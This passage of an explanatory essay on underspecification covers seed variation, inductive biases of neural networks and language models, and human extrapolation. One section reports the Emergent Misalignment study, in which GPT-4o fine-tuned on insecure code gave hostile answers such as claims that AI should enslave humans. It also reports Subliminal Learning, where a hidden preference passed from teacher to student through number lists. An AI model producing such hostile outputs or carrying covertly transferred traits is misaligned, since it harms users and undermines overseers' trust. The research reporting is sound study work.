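Noise can't explain how much accuracy varied on the subject–object swaps. Even if HANS had only 100 of them, luck would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, and the observed standard deviation was 17. Ginjala and colleagues checked their result directly by testing on nearly four times as many accented recordings. The margin of error shrank by a factor of nine, but the spread between seeds hardly changed.

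Some other findings are less certain. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types. Their accuracy varied more within individual skin types than overall, but for three of the four types examined, the small number of patients could explain this. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.03. With four independent tests, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence, and the researchers call it exploratory.

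### Models trained to differ

Comparing random seeds can also understate the problem, because every run shares the same inductive bias. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) shows this with pictures made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. During training, each tile alone is enough to predict the label, so at least four rules would fit the data. In each test, only one tile matches the label and the other three are random.

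Ordinary training found only one of the four rules. Eight networks with different starting weights all used the digit, scoring up to 99.8% when the digit was the informative tile and about 50%, which is chance, when another tile was. A researcher who changed only the seed would have seen every network learn the same rule and might have concluded that the data allowed no other.

To find the other rules, the researchers trained several networks together and penalised them for being sensitive to the same things. Let ∇f₁ and ∇f₂ be the directions in which a small change to the picture has the most effect on each network's output. The penalty is

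cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂)

which is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. On its own this produces networks that depend on a few isolated pixels, so a further penalty keeps each network sensitive to the ways in which natural pictures really vary. With both penalties and a round of fine-tuning, the best of eight networks scored 91% when the house number was the informative tile, 81% for the clothing and 67% for the vehicle. This is about as good as networks that trained on each cue directly.

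The method also works on real medical images. In Camelyon17, the task is to spot tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals. The researchers retrained only the last layer of a finished network. With ordinary training, accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital was about 68% whatever the seed. With the penalties, accuracy there varied widely above and below that figure, and the best of twelve classifiers averaged 82%. Picking the best one required labelled images from the new hospital, but fewer than a thousand were enough.

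The data permit models like these, but a company's ordinary training might never produce most of them, so they don't show what that training would produce.

### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence on the other side is that models which do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on a different test set. After they rescaled both axes, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models for a second version of the CIFAR-10 test, 99.6% for ImageNet and 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years. Changing the size of the network, the amount of training data or the length of training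 moved a model along the same line.

Where this holds, models with equal held-out accuracy also have almost equal accuracy on the new data, but they may still give different answers. Two copies of an imitator could match their demonstrator equally often in new situations and still differ in which situations they fail to match her. The closest linear fits also come from fairly small changes in the data. The replacement test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for instance, contain new images collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible.

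Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at a new one. Averaging each type of model over ten runs did not remove the variation. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models that were first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among those that were not.

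In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later found cases where the line slopes downwards. They retrained the last layer of ten networks on Camelyon17 and recorded the results after each of ten passes through the data. Within a single network, more training tended to raise accuracy slightly at the familiar hospitals and lower it at the new one. The effect was faint with ordinary training and obvious among models trained to differ. The pattern disappeared when the researchers kept only the ordinary models with the full ten passes and plotted all the networks together, which may be why earlier studies had missed it. They found similar trade-offs, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

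They attribute this to cues that help on the training distribution but mislead elsewhere, as the surgical ink may have done for the melanoma network. The held-out score then favours models that rely on such cues. A developer who keeps the model with the best held-out score, or stops training when that score peaks, would discard the models that do best outside that distribution.

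## Do large language models still diverge?

A large language model learns from a much wider range of text than the classifiers above, so fewer inputs are new to it. Its task also constrains its behaviour more, because it has to give a probability for every next token rather than one label. Reizinger and colleagues showed that models with nearly equal loss can still treat rare strings differently, but they did not show how often this happens in large models.

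### Fifty pretraining runs

Testing this requires repeating the pretraining, which is expensive. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyPythias* for Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the Pile, a 300-billion-token collection of English documents. They added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten per size. Each run used a different random seed, which changed the initial weights and how the documents were shuffled into batches.

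Runs of the same size generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. With four options, each chosen about equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so two runs with κ = 0.5 give the same answer to about five questions in eight. Some of the disagreement arises because models this small get many of the questions wrong and may guess differently each time.

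Two of the ten largest models also did clearly worse than the rest. Their training loss had spiked, which a developer would have noticed, so they are not a case of underspecification.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same runs to compare whole probability distributions instead of single answers. If p and q are the probabilities that two runs give to each possible next token s after the same text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

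KL = Σ over tokens: p(s) · log [p(s) / q(s)]

It is 0 if the runs agree exactly. If one run gives "claim" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, and both put the rest on a single alternative, the divergence is about 0.23. The researchers averaged this over 4,662 positions in held-out text from the Pile, for five runs of each size, and found four phases:

| Training step | What the models do | How similar the runs are |
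|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Give every token about the same probability | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Learn how common each token is | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Start to use the preceding text | Falls sharply |
| 2,000 to the end | Get better at using long contexts | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models |

The prediction loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 every run was getting closer to the real text while moving away from the other runs. Later, runs of the larger models reconverged faster, and those of the smallest hardly reconverged at all. One of the five 410-million-parameter runs was among the two with loss spikes, which should have made that size look less convergent than it normally is.

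The runs agreed well on frequent tokens. On rare ones they disagreed more than they had before training, but untrained models agree closely because they give every token nearly the same probability. The runs also disagreed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words like "the" and "of". This is roughly what one would expect if the loss constrains behaviour less where examples are scarce. But the test text came from the same collection as the training text, so the result applies only to sparsely covered parts of the training distribution. A shortage of examples could explain the disagreement, and if so, more of the same text would reduce it.

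### A case of close agreement

Some seed studies find very little divergence. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, expressed the content of English sentences in 96 artificial languages. The grammars differed in word order, in how they marked subjects and objects, and in how they turned a clause into a noun phrase, as in "John's destruction of the city". For each language, the researchers trained three copies of GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) with different seeds. They tested each copy on 34 points of grammar, using 100 pairs of sentences for each point in every language, to see whether it gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

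They converted the accuracy a (in percent) into a learning score based on

log(1 + e^((a − 50)/5))

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst of the three copies was 0.061 on average, with a median of 0.020. Well above chance, the score is close to (a − 50)/50, so the average gap is about three percentage points and the median gap is a single sentence pair out of 100. The formula squeezes differences below chance, where copies at 0% and 50% would be only 0.07 apart, but this affects few of the results because the mean accuracy was 88%.

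The pairs tested rules that the training corpus followed without exception, and the same pipeline produced the test sentences and the roughly 4.1 million training sentences. The copies disagreed more on some of the harder points. For example, the average gap was 0.141 for marking a nominalised clause as a possessor, as in "the destruction's cost", and only 0.24% of the nominalised clauses in the corpus had that role. Rarity is probably at most part of the explanation, because accuracy on this point was only 76%, which leaves more room to disagree than a score near 100%.

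Three small models can agree closely about regular grammar while ten others agree only moderately on science questions, since a model can learn a grammatical rule from thousands of consistent examples, but a fact about chemistry may appear only a few times in its training data.

### Further from the training text

There is less evidence about unfamiliar inputs. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models distribute their attention over the tokens of a text. On ordinary documents, agreement between each Pythia run and the average of the other nine runs of its size was 0.78 at 14 million parameters, 0.95 at 160 million and 0.94 at 410 million. In a wider comparison of models that share Pythia's tokeniser, agreement fell from 0.83 on real text to 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens.

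This fits the idea that models agree mainly where they have been trained, but the evidence is indirect. Two models can attend to different tokens and still give the same answer, and the scrambled texts covered fewer characters than the real ones. The drop also comes from the wider comparison, so it doesn't measure the effect of the seed alone.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, tested behaviour more directly. They trained small Transformers from many random seeds on artificial tasks with short sequences, then tested them on longer ones. The results could be bimodal, with some seeds producing models that coped with the longer sequences, others producing models that failed, and few in between. In such cases, the average result describes almost none of the models. As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs changed gradually.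 A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see an ability appear suddenly at some size, even though only the chance of getting it had changed.

These results don't establish whether the largest models diverge. The largest models that van der Wal and colleagues list as having been pretrained repeatedly are a set of ten with 7 billion parameters each, and their intermediate versions are not public. The trend towards agreement in larger models was found in models with fewer than half a billion parameters, mostly tested on ordinary text. Extending it to models hundreds of times larger on unfamiliar inputs would be a guess.

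### Fine-tuning the same model again

Fine-tuning is much cheaper to repeat. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several existing models to reason in Greek for a company that releases the results. One was a Qwen model from Alibaba with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of which are active for any given token. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. They repeated one configuration with three seeds and tested it on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic:

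| Seed | Mean score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The researchers estimated that the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error, which is ±3.4 points for a test of this size. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They would have needed about 11 seeds for each variant to detect a 6.3-point effect reliably.

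The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points, but three runs are too few to estimate it precisely (the 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7), and it describes only one configuration of one model. Part of the drop was due to formatting, since the model with the lowest score often left out the answer line that the scoring program reads first. There was a more systematic difference in one configuration, where changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true in logic problems from 85% to 17%, because it started answering "unknown" instead. Its performance on false and undecidable statements did not change.

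All three runs reasoned in Greek, which makes sense because the reasoning examples were in Greek. Typical lengths were 132 to 152 words. The test covered the same broad subjects as the training examples, so even near the training distribution, fine-tuning did not fully determine how the model handled logic problems.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had each model always pick its most likely next token, so rerunning the test should give the same answers. When researchers sample answers at random instead, two tests of a single model can differ. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measures this effect on labels that sort problems by difficulty, based on a model's sampled answers. With 32 answers per problem, the sets of problems that two separately trained models put in the same category had an overlap of 0.751 (the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either). Testing one model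 twice gave 0.798, so about 81% of the apparent disagreement between separately trained models also appeared with just one model.

### Behaviour outside the fine-tuning data

In the Greek study, the test resembled the training. In two other lines of work, researchers fine-tune a model on narrow data and then ask it about something else.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the security holes. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

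This looks like underspecification. "Write insecure code when asked for code" and "act against the user's interests" both fit the 6,000 examples, but they lead to different answers to questions about philosophy or money. The second rule fits less well when the examples explain why the user wants insecure code. The model did not follow either rule consistently, though, since most, but not all, of its answers to the unrelated questions were acceptable.

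Comparing seeds is harder here because the rate of bad answers is estimated from a random sample. If a model gives bad answers 20% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a standard error of 4 points. Two copies would then have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A study of seed variation in bad answers needs large samples, or repeated tests of the same copy to show how much of the variation comes from sampling.

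*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows the influence of initial weights more visibly. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on those lists. After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student were different models, but it did occur between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

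A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the student's initial weights by a small change Δ. For an input x, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The difference between their outputs is then approximately JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The component of this movement in the direction of the teacher's change is proportional to

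Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So, to this approximation, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. By moving towards all of Δ, the student can pick up the preference for owls as well as the numbers. A student with different initial weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The lists are consistent with both a model that loves owls and one that doesn't care about them, and the student's initial weights help determine which it becomes. A human demonstrator shares no initial weights with a network, so this calculation does not explain any appearance of her traits in an imitator outside the situations in her data.

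### Agreement with each other and agreement with people

Agreement between the Pythia runs peaked at κ = 0.7 about a thousand steps into training, when their accuracy had only just begun to improve. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the runs were all defaulting to the same wrong answers.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) compared Pythia models with people. People had rated how closely related a word's meanings were in two sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The researchers tested how well the distance between a model's internal responses to the word predicted those ratings. For the 14-million-parameter model, it explained 15% of the variation. They report that this model followed the same course of development with all of its other random seeds, so repeating the training did not reveal how far it was from human judgement.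 Larger models came much closer, explaining up to about 60%, compared with 64% for agreement among people.

The artificial grammars provide a less direct comparison. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld's models did best on nominalised clauses when the grammar had a combination of features found in none of the natural languages in their comparison sample. This could mean that what is easy for the models differs from what is easy for people. But what speakers need to express also shapes languages, and the researchers note that their English source material may have favoured that combination's way of building noun phrases.

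The limit of seed studies can be put in a formula. Let h be the demonstrator's answer to some new case, expressed as a number, and let f be the answer of an imitator trained with a random seed. Averaging over seeds,

E[(f − h)²] = (E[f] − h)² + Var(f)

A seed study estimates Var(f), how much the imitators differ from one another. It can't estimate the other term, how far their average answer is from the demonstrator's, because it doesn't involve h. If two imitators of the insurance adjuster disagree about whether to pay the man who reported his burst pipe two months late, at least one of them is wrong about what she would do. But ten imitators could all refuse him because they learned the same rule about reporting dates, even if she would have paid.

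## What makes a network choose one function over another?

Take six points on the line y = x, at x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and ask three learners for the value at x = 3. The first fits straight lines and gives 3. The second is a Gaussian process, a method that treats a function's values at nearby inputs as correlated and returns to a default value far from the data. If the default is zero and the correlation fades over a short distance (a short length-scale), it gives about 0. The third fits

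y = x + 0.1 · x(x − 0.2)(x − 0.4)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.8)(x − 1)

The product is zero at each of the six points, so this curve passes through all of them, but at x = 3 it gives about 26. Between 0 and 1 it stays within about 0.0001 of the straight line, so extra points from that range would hardly help distinguish the two.

The data are the same, so the three answers differ because the learners differ. Whoever sets up a Gaussian process specifies explicitly which functions it should favour. A neural network also favours some functions over others, but as a by-product of its architecture (how its units connect and what each one computes), its initial weights, gradient descent and the order of the examples.

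### How a network continues a curve

One of the most common units is the ReLU, which passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs 0. A network with one layer of these units and a single input x computes

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

Each unit switches on or off at one value of x. Beyond the last of these values, each unit's output is either zero or a straight line, so their sum is a straight line too, whatever curve the network learned at smaller values of x.

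This shows only that the network's output eventually follows a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that it happens quickly. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a fixed value, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. Their proof assumes a two-layer network, squared loss and the "neural tangent kernel regime", in which the network is infinitely wide, its weights start at suitably scaled random values and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the networks' predictions.

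A straight continuation can still have the wrong slope. Under the same assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that the network recovers a linear target everywhere, given enough data, if the training range extends in every direction from the origin. The guarantee doesn't cover the six points, because they all lie on one side of zero. With several inputs, the condition fails when some combinations never occur, as in a photo collection where camels appear only in deserts. The insurer's files also lack a combination, because no sudden loss was reported late.

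A network's activation function affects how it continues a curve outside its training range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on x² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted it almost exactly there. A ReLU network that leaves this range with a slope of about 6 continues as roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and the sigmoid network flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is standard in Transformers, produced nearly straight lines on both sides. At x = 200, a GELU network gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

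A network can extrapolate a curve well if its units resemble the target function. Xu and colleagues got good results on quadratic functions with units that square their input, but only in two-layer networks, because further layers produce higher powers.

All of these networks can output any number. Rocha and colleagues contrast them with networks that Kang and colleagues tested on eight datasets with high-dimensional inputs, such as images. As the inputs became more unusual, the outputs of those networks tended towards a constant, the one that would have minimised the average training loss. If the adjuster paid 70% of all claims, an imitator of this kind would tend towards predicting a 70% chance of payment for very strange claims, whatever they were about.

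### What gradient descent and the starting point contribute

The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, but gradient descent returns one. If it minimises (x + y − 10)², every step changes x and y by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (5, 5), the solution closest to the origin. Starting from (4, 0), it ends at (7, 3).

The same thing happens in any linear model with more weights than examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the standard result that, among all the weights that fit the data perfectly, stochastic gradient descent (the usual version, which uses a few examples at a time) finds those with the smallest sum of squares. Each step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction in which the training inputs don't vary, and whatever the starting weights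 contained in those directions stays there. The result therefore requires a linear model and a suitable starting point, such as zero. Researchers call this tendency towards small weights *implicit regularisation*, because nobody instructed the program to keep the weights small.

In this linear case, the order of the examples doesn't affect the final function, provided training continues until the fit is exact. In deep networks it can, as the speech recogniser suggests, where the order of the recordings appeared to cause most of the spread. McCoy and colleagues varied both the order and the classifier's starting weights across their 100 BERTs, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

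A preference for small weights also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the insurer records suddenness as +1 or −1 and prompt reporting as +1 or −1, and the model should output +1 for "pay" and −1 for "refuse". The two columns always agree in the files, so the smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½. The man with the burst pipe has +1 for suddenness and −1 for reporting, so he scores 0, an exact tie. Now suppose the reporting column uses +10 and −10 instead. The smallest weights become 1/101 and 10/101, and he scores

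(1 × 1 − 10 × 10)/101 = −0.98

which is a clear refusal. If the insurer multiplies the suddenness column by ten instead, he gets paid. The files contain the same information each time.

### Most settings of the weights give simple functions

Even before training, a network is more likely to compute some functions than others. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this bias in a small ReLU network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers set the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. They estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression program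 could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs.

This agrees with a general bound on the probability P(f) of getting the function f from random weights:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The derivation assumes that the rule for turning weights into a function is simple, and that many settings of the weights give the same function. It shows only what form a bias would take, so the evidence that networks are biased comes from the counts. To extend the argument to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues also assume that stochastic gradient descent samples roughly evenly from all the weight settings that fit the data.

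In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened this bias to test whether it is what makes networks generalise. They used tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, because larger initial weights weaken the preference for simple functions in these networks. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data perfectly. For each of three target functions, they trained from 1,000 starting points. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the most common learned function was typically simpler than the target. With a standard deviation of 8, the networks mostly learned functions more complex than the target and did much worse on simple targets.

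Even the second kind of network was strongly biased towards simple functions. It produced the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function, but it still usually produced a more complex one because there are so many more of them. The scale of the initial weights is therefore part of the prior, at least with tanh units. With ReLU units it made almost no difference. The preference for simplicity also didn't lead to a single answer, since networks with either scale reached many different functions from different starting points.

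Researchers use "simple" in several senses. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) concerns functions that give the same output for nearly every input. It also cites evidence that very wide networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, and that ReLU networks learn slow variations before rapid ones. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), Transformers typically learn the effects of a few inputs before interactions among many, but the reasons for the simplicity bias are not fully understood.

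### Forming questions

Networks can be compared directly with people on language. To turn "The dog can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. Both "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the auxiliary verb of the main clause" describe this. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?", which no English speaker would say, while the second gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

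McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, trained many types of network on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on questions where the rules give different answers. In a similar experiment, the networks changed a verb from the past to the present tense and had to make it agree with either its subject or the nearest noun. Every architectural feature they varied affected how the networks generalised, including some with no obvious connection to grammar. LSTMs and GRUs, for example, generalised differently, although they are closely related designs that both read a sentence one word at a time. The only networks that consistently favoured sentence structure on both tasks were those whose designers had built it in by making the connections follow the sentence's grammatical tree.

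The choice may also vary between copies of the same architecture. In a 2018 experiment described in McCoy and colleagues' BERT study, researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data consistent with two generalisations. Some types made the same generalisation every time. In other types, some copies strongly preferred one generalisation and some the other.

Real speech may contain clues to the right rule that such artificial training data lack. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023, *How Poor Is the Stimulus?*) trained LSTMs and Transformers on transcripts of adults talking to children. The networks learned to predict this text well, but their questions fitted the word-order rule better than the structural one. Children learning English reliably end up with the structural rule, so these networks extrapolate differently from children when they get roughly the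 same words. The experiment doesn't show that children must be born with a preference for sentence structure, because they also hear intonation and see what people are talking about.

Transformers can learn the structural rule instead of the word-order rule, however. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training networks long after held-out accuracy had stopped improving, and found that the networks could come to follow sentence structure. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found that Transformers trained to predict every next word learned the structural rule, while those trained on several other objectives often did not. The length of training and the exact task therefore also affect which rule a network learns. The second result is encouraging for language models, which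 learn by next-word prediction.

### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape about 96% of the time, while those of ResNet-50, an image classifier, did so 22% of the time. Either cue is usually enough to identify the object in an ordinary photograph, so the network could classify most of its training images without relying on shape.

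Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. The same architecture trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time. So the architecture could use shape, but didn't when texture worked as well.

The gap has since narrowed. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a network that classified images by shape 87% of the time. The original conclusion is also in dispute. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They found that the older networks relied mainly on local details of shape, and that newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance. Both the original experiment and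 this one found that the older networks differ from people, but the two results differ on how. This can happen because setting cues against each other shows which one a network follows, while removing a cue shows how much the network needs it.

Teney and colleagues point out that colour or texture makes more sense than shape as a cue for some tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or marking regions in medical scans. No fixed preference would suit every task, so a developer who wants a network to rely on the same cues as people has to know what those cues are for each task.

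### Simple in which description?

People often prefer simple explanations, and networks seem to prefer simple functions. But the functions that are simple for a network may not be simple for a person, so these preferences don't guarantee that an imitator will extrapolate roughly as its demonstrator would.

How a learner represents sentences determines which of the two rules for questions is shorter. If it represents a sentence as a list of words, "move the first auxiliary" is shorter, because the structural rule requires it to work out which clause is the main one. If it represents the sentence as a tree, the main auxiliary is near the top, and the structural rule is shorter. Two learners can therefore both prefer short rules and still form different questions.

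Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a function is simple only relative to a way of describing it. Counting parameters doesn't avoid this problem. The family of curves sin(αx) has one adjustable number, like the straight lines αx, but with the right choice of α it can fit any pattern of yes/no labels on certain sets of points, however large. The theorems in learning theory that connect simplicity with good generalisation concern the flexibility of a whole class of functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for a single function. Even if one existed, it would cover new examples from the training distribution, so it wouldn't show that a network agrees with a person outside that distribution.

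Program length is no more neutral, since it depends on the programming language, as it did for the switching rule. Sterkenburg (2026) adds in *Solomonoff induction* that choosing suitable languages can make the difference in program length for one particular sequence as large as you like.

A strong preference for simplicity may even lead a network away from the human answer. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems probably rely on superficial features. It proposes training a small, weak network first and treating that network's success as a warning that the data contain a shortcut. The word-matching rule behind the BERTs' errors is such a shortcut, since it is much simpler than English grammar.

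Simplicity still counts against curves like the one that reaches 26 at x = 3. An imitator that learns from human writing may also learn human concepts, and rules that are short for people would then be short for it as well. Ahuja and colleagues found some support for a link of this sort, as their Transformers tended to follow sentence structure on datasets where a grammar with nested phrases was the simplest description. But simplicity doesn't favour either the suddenness rule or the date rule. In the linear model above, the choice between them depended on which column had the larger numbers.

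## How do people extrapolate from examples?

An imitator can only extrapolate like its demonstrator if the two have similar inductive biases, and psychologists have measured some of people's biases. Since the 1960s they have run function-learning experiments, in which people learn how one quantity depends on another. A participant sees an input, such as a dose of a drug, guesses its effect and then sees the right answer. After many rounds the feedback stops, and the participant makes predictions for new inputs, both within and outside the range of the earlier ones.

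### Learning the middle of a scale

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, taught 108 students how the amount of an unknown substance affects a person's level of arousal. Amounts could range from 0 to 100 and arousal from 0 to 250, but all 200 training rounds used amounts between 30 and 70. A third of the students learned a straight line, y = 2.2x + 30, another third an exponential curve that rises more and more slowly, and the rest an upside-down U, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12. All the students then made 45 predictions without feedback, 15 inside the training range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

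By the end of training the average error was 2.4 points, and on new amounts inside the range it was 3.2. Outside the range, the students' answers went far beyond any they had learned and followed the general shape of the function, but on average they were too low on the line and too high on both curves. The error depended strongly on function and region (F = 27.4, which corresponds to about 36% of the variance once the other effects are set aside). The number of different amounts students had trained on (8, 20 or 50) made no reliable difference.

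The errors on the curves are roughly what straight lines would produce. Both curves bend downwards, so a straight line that leaves the training range at the curve's own slope lies above the curve on either side. For the upside-down U, this line would reach about 77 at amounts of 0 and 100, where the true value is about 2. The students who extrapolated at both ends gave average answers of 63 at the low extreme and 81 at the high one. An imitator of these students should therefore give answers in that region too, rather than the correct value.

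A tendency to extrapolate in straight lines doesn't explain why people's answers were too low even when the true relationship was a straight line. The answer scale may be part of the reason. It ended at 250, the correct answer for an amount of 100, so any error there had to be an underestimate. At the low end, people could err in either direction. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, describe a known tendency for people to expect an output of zero for an input of zero, which would lower their answers at that end. They cite a later experiment by Kwantes and Neal that also found underestimation.

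Of the 36 students who learned the upside-down U, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five did so only at the low end, and two stuck to answers they had learned. DeLosh and colleagues note that training and interpolation alone would not have revealed these differences. People who had the same examples and learned them about equally well still responded differently outside the training range, much as the networks in earlier sections did.

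### Rules or similar cases?

One account of these results is that people learn a rule, such as the coefficients of a polynomial. DeLosh and colleagues fitted such a model to the last 50 training rounds and used it to predict the answers that followed. The model continued the line and the upside-down U correctly, so it did not predict the errors people made.

Another account is that people remember examples and answer a new question as they would answer a similar old one. The model built on this idea did well inside the training range but hardly extrapolated, whatever its settings. It describes the two students who never went beyond the answers they saw in training much better than it describes the other students.

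A hybrid called EXAM fitted best. It finds a remembered example close to the new input and corrects that example's answer along a straight line:

answer = answer for the remembered example + slope between its neighbours × distance from it

This reproduces the high answers on the two curves. EXAM produced the low answers on the straight line only when its settings were fitted to that group. With the same settings for all three functions, it continued the line correctly.

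Later work questions parts of this account. EXAM learns gradually, but Seow, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, replicated a 2014 experiment and found preliminary evidence that some participants discover a rule suddenly. *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (2021) challenges the use of accurate extrapolation to test whether someone has learned a rule. For instance, a student might know that arousal rises and then falls symmetrically but still misjudge how steeply.

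### Two descriptions of the same prior

A third account describes a good solution to the problem without specifying the mental steps. The learner starts with a prior over functions, updates it by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of all the functions. Cohen and colleagues' idealised imitator does the same with programs.

Rules and similarity turn out to be special cases of this. Suppose the learner believes that the function is a line, y = b₀ + b₁x, and gives b₀ and b₁ independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Before any data arrive, the outputs at two inputs x and x′ then have the covariance

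K(x, x′) = 1 + x · x′

K is the *kernel*, the learner's assumption about how the outputs at two inputs are related. A learner who relies on similarity has a different kernel, such as

K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Take the inputs 2 and 10. For the believer in lines, the two outputs have a correlation of 0.93, so learning one says a lot about the other. For the similarity learner with ℓ = 2, the correlation is about one in ten million.

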